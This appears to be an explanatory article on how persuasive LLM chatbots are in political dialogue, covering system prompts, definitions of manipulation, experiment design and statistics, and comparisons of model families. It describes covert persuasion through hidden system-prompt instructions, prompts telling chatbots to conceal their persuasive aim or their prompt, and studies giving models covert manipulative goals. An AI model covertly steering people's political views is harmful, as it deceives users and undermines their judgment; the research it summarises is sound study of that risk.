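# How persuasive language models are in political dialogue, and what system prompts change

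## What a system prompt is and what counts as persuasion

Political persuasion by language models means using an AI chatbot to change what people think of a policy, a candidate or a party. Typically, a person types an opinion, the chatbot replies with arguments for one side, and they continue for a few rounds. Researchers have run tens of thousands of these conversations with paid participants, and the participants' opinions do change. How much they change depends on the model, its training, the setting, and written instructions that the chatbot receives before the conversation and that the person usually never sees.

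### How a language model becomes a chatbot

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a large amount of writing, adjusting the numbers inside it, called weights, until it predicts the next word well. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, has 405 billion weights and was trained on roughly 15.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At this stage the model is bad at conversation. If a user types in a question, it may well produce more questions instead of an answer, because lists of questions are common on the web.

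Post-training comes after this and shapes how the model converses and follows instructions. Companies such as OpenAI and xAI publish little about how they do it, but Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) described their own process in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They started with models whose weights anyone can download and turned them into ordinary chatbots by training them further on 100,000 sample conversations. Then they trained for persuasion in two ways. In one, the models learned to imitate about 9,000 conversations that had already proved persuasive. In the other, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies at every turn, a second model predicted how far each would shift the participant's opinion, and the participant saw only the reply with the largest predicted shift.

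All this takes data, computing power and some technical skill. Writing a system prompt takes a text box.

### System prompts and user messages

A system prompt is text in ordinary language that a developer or operator places before the conversation to set the model's task and manner. The user's message comes after it and has lower priority. In an example from Neumann, Pi and Singh's *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), the system prompt forbids copyrighted content, so the model refuses when a user asks for a picture of Mario and Luigi rescuing Princess Peach. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) notes that system-level instructions can also persist from one conversation to the next, whereas a user's message mostly concerns the request at hand.

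A chatbot's instructions can come in several layers. The company that built the model sets basic rules that no one else may override. A business or campaign that builds its own chatbot on the model adds another prompt. Many products also let users write standing preferences, but these rank below the other instructions, which users cannot inspect. Models learn this ranking in training and sometimes fail to follow it. For example, people have tricked commercial chatbots into printing their hidden prompts, and collections of leaked prompts circulate online. Most providers still keep their prompts confidential, and some instruct the model to decline if a user asks to see them.

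Companies can also change system prompts quickly. Neumann and colleagues trace one week of edits to the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. On 9 July 2025, xAI deleted a line that encouraged politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 12 July it added a similar line back. On 15 July it added an instruction to rely on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. None of these edits required retraining the model. A person who asks a chatbot for a fair summary of the minimum-wage debate could therefore get a different answer a few days later, with no sign that anyone had edited its instructions.

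### The parts of a persuasion prompt

A prompt for political persuasion can be very short:

> Persuade the user to oppose a $15 federal minimum wage. Lead with facts and studies. Be positive and respectful. Keep each reply under 200 words. Do not tell the user that your goal is to persuade.

This system prompt is invented, but each of its five sentences closely resembles an instruction used in a published experiment. In order, the sentences set the position to argue, the strategy, the tone, the length, and whether the chatbot discloses its purpose.

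The position a chatbot argues for is the easiest part of its system prompt to change. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) had chatbots argue about the minimum wage and about college tuition for undocumented immigrants. In their second experiment, the chatbot always took the side the participant had rejected beforehand. To reverse its position, the researchers only swapped the words "oppose" and "support" in the prompt.

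The strategy is the method of arguing. With a plain prompt, the researcher asks the model to persuade and leaves the method open. Researchers use an information prompt to ask for facts, evidence and studies. Chen and colleagues copied theirs word for word from Hackenburg and colleagues. In it, the model is told to act as a canvasser who cites specific research, looks for facts the user is unlikely to know, and builds a logical case instead of appealing to emotion. In other prompts, the model is told to use personal stories, or to listen at length before arguing.

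Tone is separate from strategy, though prompts often specify both in one sentence. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The standard prompt for Canada and Poland asked for an approach that was "subtle, positive, respectful, and fact-based". The first three words set the tone, while "fact-based" sets the kind of argument the model may use. For another group of participants, the researchers removed "fact-based" and forbade factual argument but kept the other three words, which changed the strategy while leaving the tone instructions the same.

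Length matters because a short reply has less room for evidence. In an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure, Lin and colleagues asked for replies of ideally less than 200 words. In their plain prompt, Chen and colleagues only asked the model to be concise.

The information prompt forbids the model to tell users that it aims to persuade them. The plain prompt has no such line, and in a sample conversation that Chen and colleagues print, the chatbot begins by introducing itself as an AI designed to "discuss and persuade" on policy issues. Users can still know what a prompt tells the model to hide. One of the Polish prompts ends with the words "Never reveal your prompt", but participants in these election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

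Since each part of a system prompt can change on its own, an experimenter can in principle vary one, hold the others fixed and learn what that part does. Published comparisons often change several parts at once. When Chen and colleagues compare the plain prompt with the information prompt, the strategy changes, but the request for concise replies also disappears and the ban on disclosure appears. In the no-facts prompts, Lin and colleagues kept the respectful tone but also told the model that it was part of a research study. When two such prompts produce different results, the difference may not be due entirely to the change in strategy.

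Many prompts have further parts. The Canadian prompt gave the participant's voting intention and the issue they cared most about, so that the model could tailor its case. The researchers put the participant's written reasons for caring about that issue in the opening user message rather than in the system prompt.

### Information, persuasion and manipulation

*Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a research survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), defines persuasion as a deliberate effort to change what someone thinks or does in a direction chosen beforehand. Information that changes someone's mind without that aim is not persuasion. For example, someone who learns from a chatbot that the federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour may come to favour raising it, but nobody set the chatbot up to produce that result.

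Manipulation is harder to define. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, says that persuasion offers people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation deceives them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) adds that manipulation often works covertly, by obscuring the influencer's intentions or by exploiting emotional and cognitive weaknesses to bypass careful thought. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, instead treat manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion. They contrast it with "rational persuasion", which has open goals, relies on sound evidence and leaves people room to deliberate. They define deception as manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs.

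In these accounts, manipulation works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment, while ordinary persuasion gives them reasons they can examine. The accounts differ on whether manipulation is a kind of persuasion or something related but separate, which is mostly a matter of labels.

The same words may or may not count as persuasion. For example, a chatbot might write, "Economists at the state university estimate that this measure would cost 10,000 jobs."

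- A voter has asked for the main forecasts, the estimate is real, and the chatbot lists it beside others that point the opposite way. This is information.
- The estimate is real, and the voter knows that the chatbot belongs to the campaign against the measure. This is persuasion, and the voter can check the estimate and discount the source.
- The estimate does not exist, and the operator told the model to make up convincing statistics. This is deception, and so manipulation.
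- The estimate is real, but the voter takes the chatbot for a neutral assistant, while a hidden instruction makes it argue against the measure and leave out every forecast that favours it.

The last case is the contested one. Every word the voter reads is true, and they could look the estimate up, but they have no reason to because they do not know that someone selected it for them. This plainly fails the test of open goals that Akbulut and colleagues set for rational persuasion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal "without their full awareness or understanding", which also fits this case. Limiting manipulation to outright lies would exclude it, but that seems too lenient, since people normally weigh a claim partly by who is making it and why, and the hidden instruction prevents the voter from doing so.

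Language models also sometimes make false statements that nobody asked for. If the claim about 10,000 jobs is such an error, the operator did not deliberately deceive the voter, but the voter is as wrong about the measure as if the operator had.

Akbulut and colleagues turned these distinctions into test conditions by using system prompts to give a model a covert goal. In one condition, the prompt directed the model to use specific manipulative techniques. In another, it named no techniques and told the model not to invent misinformation or deceive. The researchers also distinguish process harm, which lies in the attempt to get around someone's reasoning whether or not it works, from outcome harm, which arises only if the person's beliefs or behaviour change to their own disadvantage. The European Union's AI Act focuses mainly on outcomes, prohibiting manipulative techniques where they cause,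 or are likely to cause, significant harm.

### From written messages to live conversations

In most of the early experiments, participants read a short argument written by a model and then reported their views. Noels and colleagues describe how Bai and others did this with GPT-3-era models on policies such as an assault weapons ban and a carbon tax, how Goldstein and others tested propaganda articles, and how Hackenburg and Margetts tried tailoring messages to the reader. Live dialogue drew wide attention in 2024, when Costello and others had GPT-4 talk with believers in conspiracy theories for three rounds and found that their belief was weaker for weeks afterwards. Studies at first disagreed about whether conversation is more persuasive than a written message. Argyle and others found that a six-turn chat did no better than a single generic text, but Hackenburg and colleagues tested both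 formats in the same large experiments and found conversation clearly more persuasive. The models in the pre-2025 studies are now several generations old, so their results are mainly of historical interest. The newest work moves outside the survey setting. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave people a working everyday assistant and changed its instructions for two months.

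### Who might write such prompts

Researchers wrote nearly all the persuasion prompts whose effects have been publicly measured, but others have obvious reasons to write them. Chatbots appeal to campaigns partly because of price. Simon cites an estimate of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for chatbots, including the cost of reaching people, compared with about $100 for traditional methods. Public bodies might want to talk people out of conspiracy theories or persuade them to quit smoking. A state might want to stir up unrest in a rival country, and it would not need a commercial provider's permission. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that many open models can run on a laptop, outside any company's safeguards.

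A campaign's chatbot would probably attempt overt persuasion, arguing one side throughout a conversation about the issue. Chatbot companies already have an audience and control the top layer of instructions, so they could attempt covert persuasion, slipping arguments for one side into conversations about other things. Grok became a public example of this concern in May 2025, when it began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated chats. Velez and colleagues tested a subtler treatment, a single undisclosed addition to an otherwise unchanged system prompt.

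More than a billion people now use AI chatbots, so an edit to one paragraph of a system prompt can reach a larger audience than any canvassing operation could. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that about half of US adults use chatbots and that millions have turned to them for election information. Only a small share of conversations touch on elections, which limits what a hidden instruction can do, but adding one takes almost no effort.

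Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, ask who controls this capacity to persuade. They expect future campaign rules to require openness about the goals of post-training, disclosure when people are talking to an AI, and limits on political outreach. Telling users that they are talking to an AI would not tell them what its system prompt says. Neumann and colleagues note that some jurisdictions have started to require vendors to disclose system prompts for compliance purposes, but most users still cannot read them.

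## How experiments measure whether a chatbot changed someone's mind

Researchers run randomised experiments on people to measure how well a chatbot's system prompt works, because reading the prompt shows only what its author wanted. Most of these experiments follow the same steps.

### A standard experiment, step by step

The British experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, with 76,977 participants, are typical of the design.

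1. **Recruitment.** Adults sign up through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They pass a short writing test and read a consent form, which explains that they may talk to an AI.
2. **Opinion before.** Software picks a political issue for each participant, who rates three statements about it on a scale from 0 to 100 and explains the rating in a text box.
3. **Random assignment.** Software assigns each participant by chance to a persuading chatbot or to a control group. It also picks at random which model the person meets and which strategy the system prompt contains.
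4. **Conversation.** Participants must send at least two messages and may send up to ten. Two were enough to earn the fee, but the average conversation ran to seven turns and nine minutes.
5. **Opinion after.** Participants rate the same three statements again straight away. Then they rate the conversation and read an explanation of the study.
6. **Follow-up.** In the first of the three studies, the researchers asked people the same questions again a month later.

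A few experiments also record signatures or donations, which need not move in step with stated opinions.

The choice of participants can affect the result as much as the treatment does. Velez and colleagues tested overt persuasion on universal basic income twice. In a pilot with 1,000 people from Prolific, one conversation moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations (SD) with one model and 0.82 SD with another. In the main study, which recruited registered voters by email, one conversation moved opinion by 0.36 SD. The voters had also answered weekly questions about basic income for almost two months by then and may have settled on an answer, which could explain part of the gap. Still, a figure from one paid panel is an unreliable estimate for a whole electorate.

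### The average treatment effect

Each participant has two possible final answers: the one they would give after talking to the persuading chatbot, Y(1), and the one they would give after the control activity, Y(0). The average treatment effect (ATE) is the average gap between them:

> ATE = average of [ Y(1) − Y(0) ] over all participants

Nobody can observe both answers for the same person. Random assignment gets around this, because it makes the two groups alike on average before the conversation. The difference between their average final answers is then an unbiased estimate of the ATE:

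> estimated effect = (average Y in the chatbot group) − (average Y in the control group)

If final agreement averages 58 in the chatbot group and 49 in the control group, the persuasive effect is 9 percentage points (pp) on the 0–100 scale. This average effect would be the same whether everyone moved by 9 points or one person in five moved by 45 and the rest stayed put.

The trouble with this simple estimate is noise. People differ from each other on the minimum wage by far more than 9 points, so one group may start out a little more favourable by luck. Researchers therefore usually fit a regression that includes the first answer, X:

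> Y = α + τT + βX + ε

T is 1 for people who met the chatbot and 0 for the others, τ is the effect, β is how strongly the first answer predicts the last one, and ε is whatever remains unexplained. The fitted effect works out as

> τ = (difference in average Y) − β × (difference in average X)

If the chatbot group happened to start 2 points higher and β is 0.8, the regression subtracts 1.6 points from the raw difference of 9, leaving 7.4.

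Adjusting for the first answer also makes the estimate more precise, because most of the variation in final answers existed before the conversation. If the first and last answers have a correlation of r, adjustment multiplies the variance of the estimate by about 1 − r². With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 30 points in their opinions, the unadjusted estimate has a standard error of about 1.9 points. If r = 0.8, adjustment reduces that to about 1.1, and an unadjusted study would need almost three times as many people to match it. Subtracting each person's first answer from their last is a cruder adjustment, which fixes β at 1 instead of estimating it from the data.

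There are variants. Velez and colleagues centre each background variable on its average and let its slope differ between the two groups:

> Y = α + τT + β(X − average X) + γT(X − average X) + ε

Because of the centring, τ is still the average effect, even if the chatbot works better on some starting opinions than on others. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) had 6,923 people hold 18,978 conversations. Conversations with the same person are not independent, so the paper's statistical model also includes a term for each participant and each persuader.

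In every version, the adjustment variables must be measured before the conversation. Adjusting for how much people liked the chatbot, for example, could remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

### Choices that change the size of the effect

The measured effect of a chatbot depends on what the control group does. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, most of the control group watched a 30-second non-political video, and some saw a blank page because a campaign advert failed to load. The measured effect therefore includes any effect of spending several minutes typing to an AI. Velez and colleagues had the control group chat with a bot about autumn, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also used a chat on a neutral topic, which isolates the effect of the political content. The choice of control probably matters little for opinions on the minimum wage but could matter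 a lot for opinions on AI.

Some published differences are not measured against a neutral control. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 pp further on the 0–100 scale than a 200-word message from the same model, making the conversation 41% more persuasive. The conversation's full effect was therefore roughly 10 pp and the message's roughly 7 pp, so quoting 2.94 pp as the effect of the chatbot would understate it by a factor of three.

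Whom the chatbot argues with makes a larger difference to the measured effect. If it always defends the same position, some participants already agree and have little room to move. Hackenburg and colleagues found an average effect of 9.4 percentage points across all their conditions, but 15.2 points among people who disagreed at the start. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues and in the basic income study, the chatbot always argued against the participant's prior view, so those results should be compared with the 15.2-point figure.

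When researchers select people because they oppose a policy, some will give a milder answer the second time whatever happens in between, because extreme answers are partly due to chance. Comparing them with a control group that had the same starting views corrects for this drift, but simply counting converts does not. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report that 48% of initial opponents supported the policy after talking to an AI. Some of them might have switched anyway, so 48% does not measure the AI's effect. It is more informative to compare that figure with the 24–34% of opponents who switched after talking to human persuaders.

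The other complication is that the side each person hears depends on their prior views and is not randomly assigned. In the basic income study, one overt conversation moved prior supporters by 0.42 SD and prior opponents by 0.22 SD. The case against basic income may be easier to make, or its supporters may have held their view less firmly. The design cannot separate these explanations.

Participants usually know that they are talking to an AI, and they can often tell when it is trying to persuade them. People in the overt basic income chat rated the chatbot 1.55 SD higher on "trying to persuade me" than people in the autumn chat did. This knowledge could inflate the measured effect if participants guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, or shrink it if they resist more. Velez and colleagues cite two relevant studies. Boissin and others found that AI dialogues weakened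 conspiracy beliefs even when people thought they were talking to a human, so the effect does not seem to depend on the label "AI". DiGiuseppe and Robison found that models persuade less when people perceive them as politically biased.

### One conversation in four units

The figures below all describe the same few minutes of overt conversation about basic income, and they show how much the choice of unit matters.

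| Unit | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.36 | About a third of the typical spread of opinion |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.49 | Half a step, for example halfway from "neutral" to "support" |
| Share of the scale's length | 12% | 0.49 of the four steps between the two ends |
| Support or not | 21 pp | 21 more people in every hundred on the chatbot's side |

The first two rows give the same effect in different units. Dividing 0.49 points by the standard deviation of about 1.4 points gives roughly 0.36 (with rounding). The third row roughly shows how the result might look on a 0–100 scale. The last uses only one of the three survey questions, about a payment of $1,500 a month, and counts support as a vote for it and every other answer as a vote against.

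The same change in opinion can look small as an average and large as a count of people who switched sides. An average shift of half a step can take 21 in every hundred people across the line between support and non-support, because many people start close to that line. For example, if 49 people in a hundred moved up one step and the others stayed where they were, the average would rise by 0.49, and 21 of the 49 could have crossed the line.

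How many people cross depends on where they start. Chen and colleagues report both versions of their first experiment:

| Issue | Average starting opinion (1–5) | Effect in points | Effect on the yes-or-no measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage (chatbot argued against a rise) | 4.15 | 0.519 | 13.6 pp |
| In-state tuition (chatbot argued in favour) | 2.83 | 0.569 | 20.3 pp |

The two effects are within 10% of each other in points, but the second is about 50% larger on the yes-or-no measure, which registers only changes of side. This is probably because most participants firmly supported a higher minimum wage, and many of them moved from strong to mild support without changing sides. The choice of scale can also change how models rank. On the minimum wage, GPT-4.1 moved opinion more than Grok 4 in points (0.518 against 0.460) but less on the yes-or-no measure (11.7 against 12.7 pp). The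 second gap is well within the margin of error, so the reversal may be due to chance.

Splitting a scale into two categories also loses information. The basic income effect is 13 times its standard error on the full scale and 10 times on the yes-or-no item. The loss hardly matters for a large effect, but it can make a small one undetectable.

Dividing the answers into two groups also gives researchers some freedom, because they can count neutral answers with either side and get different totals. Chen and colleagues committed to a yes-or-no measure in a plan filed before they collected data. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that they had not specified in advance how they would divide the answers.

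Standard deviations are useful for comparing studies with different scales, but they depend on the sample. Among people who already think alike, answers vary less, so the same shift on the scale equals more standard deviations. For readers who want to know how a chatbot might affect a vote, the yes-or-no figure is the most natural measure if it comes with the starting level of support, though it still records survey answers rather than actual votes.

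### People who drop out

Some participants quit before giving a final answer. If the chatbot annoys the people who disagree most with its position and they quit, the remaining participants will look more persuaded than the full group would have. Random assignment does not prevent this, because participants quit after they are assigned.

Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants before the final answer, with some evidence that the rate differed between conditions. To check whether this affected their results, they filled in each missing final answer with that person's first answer, which assumes that the chatbot had not changed the views of anyone who left. Their main results barely changed.

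A stricter check assumes the worst. On a yes-or-no measure, a researcher can suppose that everyone missing from the chatbot group rejected its position and that everyone missing from the control group accepted it. This gives the lowest effect consistent with the data, and the opposite assumption gives the highest. The gap between the two bounds is the sum of the missing shares:

> upper bound − lower bound = (share missing, chatbot group) + (share missing, control group)

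In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, between 1.4% and 2% of final answers were missing in the chatbot groups, compared with 0.25% in the control group. Although these rates differ, the bounds on the effect are only about 2 percentage points apart, so no pattern of quitting could explain away an effect of 13.6 percentage points.

Bounds widen quickly as more people leave. In the basic income study, 19% of each group missed the final survey, which would put the bounds 38 percentage points apart, too wide to be useful. But the overt conversation took place inside that survey, so it cannot have driven away people who never opened the survey. Of those who answered the questions before the chat, more than 99% in each group also answered the ones after it. The missing 19% limit whom the result describes, but they are unlikely to bias the comparison between the groups much.

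### How much remains after a month

Most published effects come from questions asked within minutes of the conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up after one month, 36% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained in one set of conversations and 42% in another. At those rates, an immediate effect of 10 percentage points would shrink to about 4.

These percentages describe the average effect, so they don't show how many participants stayed persuaded. If 40% of the effect remained, four in ten participants could have stayed persuaded while the rest went back to their old view, or everyone could have kept two fifths of their shift. The percentages also cover only people who came back for the follow-up.

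Velez and colleagues also measured how long persuasion lasted in a side experiment where a chatbot presented social media favourably. The effect was 0.168 SD at first and 0.101 SD three weeks later, so about 60% remained, though both estimates are imprecise. They cancelled a planned later survey on basic income, so it is unknown how much of the 21 percentage point effect lasted.

Participants who only wanted to please the researchers also have less reason to do so when their attitudes are measured again a month later. Any effect that remains is therefore better evidence of a real change of mind. It is also more relevant to an election, unless the conversation takes place just before people vote.

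### Cheaper substitutes for human participants

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive, and some kinds of persuasion, such as talking someone into a scam, would be unethical to test on them. Researchers have therefore built automated measures, which capture different things.

The simplest experiments measure only the language used. In *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024) had language models rewrite short texts, such as clickbait headlines, debate remarks and appeals for donations, to sound more or less persuasive. For each of 2,697 pairs of original and rewritten texts, three people judged which version used more persuasive language and by how much. The researchers trained a small model to predict these judgments. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.845 with the human scores,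 where 1 would mean identical rankings. Predictions based on text length reached only 0.388.

Pauli and colleagues used this scorer to test system prompts. They asked Llama 3 only to paraphrase texts, and it used much more persuasive language when the system prompt called it a journalist for a tabloid than when the prompt called it a journalist for a scientific magazine. They state explicitly that they measure a style of writing, regardless of whether it persuades anyone, so a dry list of statistics could score low and still change minds.

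Another approach uses a second language model as a judge. In *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), the judge decides only whether a message attempts to persuade. Three researchers labelled a sample of messages by hand, and the paper reports that the judge agreed with them perfectly on harmless matters of opinion and moderately on other topics. The judge had trouble distinguishing finer degrees of persuasive strength. This method can show how readily a model attempts persuasion, but not how much it would change anyone's mind.

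Asking a model how it would react to a message is an even less reliable way to measure belief change. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) had six models rate how likely they were to endorse tweets about the war in Ukraine, on a scale from 1 to 5. For tweets that used techniques such as slogans and name-calling, the average was about 2.1 when the prompt described a typical social media user, 2.4 for a left-leaning user and 3.4 for a right-leaning one. Changing one word in the prompt, from "left" to "right", raised the average by a full point. The researchers do not present these ratings as a measure of belief change.

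Simulated listeners come closest to a real experiment. One model argues with another, which plays a member of the public and reports its opinion before and after. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compared such simulations with individual people. They asked 391 British participants for their opinions before and after reading Reddit comments on three topics, including basic income. They then gave six models each participant's profile and first answer, and asked them to predict the second.

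On average, five of the six models showed no clear bias in either direction. Individual predictions were much less accurate, missing the real answer by 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale, which is more than the whole effect of a typical persuasive conversation. The models changed their answers more often than people did but by smaller amounts, and tended towards neutral answers. They also failed to predict which comments people would find convincing, which a researcher needs to know when comparing persuaders. Without the participant's real first answer, the simulations failed completely, even when the models were given age, gender or personality.

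The choice of listener also affects the result. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports that a naive persuader too easily convinced an ordinary model playing the listener, but failed to convince a listener built around an explicit network of beliefs. Switching listeners changed the ranking of leading models as well.

These methods rank models differently, which suggests that they don't all measure the same ability. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published methods on the same fifteen models, and seven models came first on at least one method. The average rank correlation among the eight methods that gave stable results was 0.25, mostly because they placed the smallest models near the bottom, and it fell to zero when only the five frontier models were compared.

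Part of the explanation is that a score reflects both a model's ability to persuade and its willingness to try. One method asks a model to convince a listener of a false claim. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked low because it corrected the claim in 64% of its attempts. When it did argue as asked, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across models. General capability accounts for another part. On one test of ordinary persuasion, the ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with scores on standard tests of knowledge and instruction-following.

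None of this compares the scores with real changes of opinion. Dementaviciute and colleagues describe earlier checks against human data as strong for methods that grade arguments and mixed for methods that measure changes in belief. The most encouraging case is the model Hackenburg and colleagues used to pick replies, because it was trained on real opinion change in 56,283 conversations with human participants. It raised the effect of open models on new participants by 2.3 pp on the 0–100 scale, so a well-trained scorer can pick the better of several replies. No automated method is yet trusted enough to replace the human experiment for estimating how many people a chatbot would persuade.

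### Comparing chatbots with public deliberation

An effect of 10 percentage points could come from good information or from manipulation, and its size doesn't show which. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, try to distinguish the two by using deliberative polls as a standard. In such a poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. The change in their answers shows roughly how opinions shift when people have time, information and others to discuss the issue with. People can accept this standard without agreeing beforehand on which direction is right, as long as they agree that the process is fair.

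The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals cover taxes, benefits, energy, voting rules and the behaviour of AI chatbots. Then 4,088 people on Prolific each discussed one group of proposals with one of six models, or chatted about travel as a control. The researchers instructed the models to act as discussion partners rather than argue for a side.

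Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations. This held for the political questions (p = 0.02) and the questions about chatbots (p = 0.01), but not among people who had talked about travel. The six models changed opinions in similar ways, although participants liked some much less than others.

However, deliberation brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, by 0.31 points on a 0–10 scale, and the AI conversations did not. Opinions spread out slightly after the AI chats, though not significantly more than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that chatbots may be more likely to tell people what they want to hear than a fellow citizen with opposing views would be.

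The result is encouraging but limited evidence that ordinary chatbots inform more than they mislead. It concerns averages over proposals, so it could hold even if a model misled many individuals in opposite directions. More than half of the proposals are about chatbots, and talking to a chatbot is an unusual kind of evidence about them. The polls go out of date quickly, cover only the United States and depend on who chose the briefing materials. A model's results could also differ from a poll's because the model gave people better information than the organisers did, which is one reason the researchers advise against training models to match the poll.

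A deceptive chatbot could also easily pass this test. If deliberation happens to raise support for nuclear power, a chatbot with hidden instructions to promote nuclear power would pass on that question even if it persuaded people with invented statistics. Someone would have to read the chatbot's messages to detect the deception.

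## How persuasive power differs between model families

A model family is the line of models that one company releases under a shared name, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini or xAI's Grok. The fullest comparison of these four is by Chen and colleagues, who tested seven models on 19,145 people in experiments on the minimum wage and college tuition. Claude models shifted opinion most on average and Grok 4 least. The gap between those two is well supported, but the order of the rest is much less certain.

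### Seven models and two issues

The first experiment ran in August 2025 with 12,988 people from Prolific. Half considered a proposal to raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour, and the other half considered a proposal to let undocumented immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition rate at state colleges. The chatbots always argued against the wage increase and for the tuition proposal, whatever the participant already thought. Each person in the chatbot group talked with one of four models, which had either a plain prompt or an information prompt. The survey moved people on after 500 seconds. In a typical conversation, the participant typed 68 words and the chatbot 614.

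The effects below are in percentage points on the yes-or-no measure, which counts any degree of agreement with the chatbot's side as support. Each effect is an average over the two prompts, with a standard error of 1.1 to 1.4 points.

| Model | Against a higher minimum wage | For in-state tuition |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.9 | 22.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.1 | 20.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.7 | 19.0 |
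| Grok 4 | 12.7 | 18.8 |

By November 2025, three of the companies had released newer models, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 6,157 people. This time the chatbot always argued against the participant's own view, so there were four debates instead of two.

| Model | For tuition | Against tuition | For a higher minimum wage | Against a higher minimum wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.4 | 7.1 | 20.1 | 16.2 |
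| GPT-5 | 22.5 | 9.1 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 25.2 | 5.2 | 15.2 | 13.4 |
| Grok 4 | 19.1 | 4.9 | 13.3 | 10.2 |
| Typical standard error | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 1.5 |

Grok 4 came last in all four debates, and the result was the same on the five-point scale. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first in three of the four debates.

Neither willingness to argue nor length explains this order. Every chatbot in the first experiment argued as instructed, and the second experiment had only one refusal, in which Claude discussed both sides instead. GPT-5 wrote a median of 1,096 words per conversation, compared with Claude's 769, but was no more persuasive, while Gemini 3 and Grok 4 wrote almost the same amount as each other.

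### How firm the ranking is

The clearest evidence is on the minimum wage. Averaged over both sides of the debate, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an effect of 16.7 pp and Grok 4 had an effect of 10.7 pp, each with a standard error of 1.4. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

> √(1.4² + 1.4²) ≈ 2.0

The gap of 6.0 points is three times its standard error, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 10 points. This interval is slightly too wide because the researchers compared both models with the same control group. Chance variation in that group shifts both effects equally and cancels out of the difference.

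The evidence for a difference between the models looks much weaker when both issues are combined. Claude's effect is 18.7 pp with a standard error of 5.1, and Grok's is 11.8 pp with a standard error of 3.0. The gap is slightly larger, at 6.9 points, but the same calculation now gives it a standard error of 5.9.

This happens because of how Chen and colleagues combined the debates. They used a random-effects meta-analysis, which treats the four debates as a sample from a wider range of possible debates and estimates the average effect across that range. Roughly,

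> standard error of the combined effect ≈ √[(b² + s²) / k]

Here b is how much the true effect varies from one debate to another, s is the typical standard error within one debate, and k is the number of debates. For Claude, b is about 10 points, s is about 2.6 and k is 4, which gives a standard error of about 5. Almost all of that error comes from b, because Claude's effect ranged from 7.1 to 31.4 points. Recruiting more people would shrink only s. For the two tuition debates alone, the method gives Claude an average effect of 19.3 points with an interval from −4.5 to 43.1, even though Claude clearly moved people in both.

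A wide interval is appropriate for predicting how Claude would do on a new issue, but it is misleading for comparing Claude with Grok. Most of the variation is common to all the models, since they all did well arguing for tuition and badly arguing against it. Subtracting Grok's score from Claude's within each debate removes this shared variation. Claude's leads are 12.3, 2.2, 6.8 and 6.0 points, which average 6.8 with a standard error of about 1.8. An average lead nearly four times its standard error is very unlikely to be chance.

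By the same method, Claude's average lead over GPT-5 is 2.9 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.9, so the two may well be equally persuasive. On the five-point scale they almost tie overall (0.58 for Claude and 0.56 for GPT-5), and GPT-5 is ahead on the minimum wage, 0.63 to 0.57. The comparison also depends on the prompt, since GPT-5 had the larger average effect with the plain prompt alone (20.4 percentage points, against 17.4 for Claude). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 are only about one percentage point apart on the yes-or-no measure.

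The results are also weak evidence about model families, because each experiment tested only one model per company, and the case for Claude as a family rests on two models. Grok 4 was in both experiments, so it can serve as a rough baseline. Claude Sonnet 4 beat it by 3.6 points when arguing for tuition and by 3.2 when arguing against a higher minimum wage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat it by 12.3 and 6.0 points on the same topics. Claude may have become more persuasive between versions, but the second experiment included only people who disagreed with the chatbot, so the gaps from the two experiments are not strictly comparable.

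### Larger effects for the Democratic position

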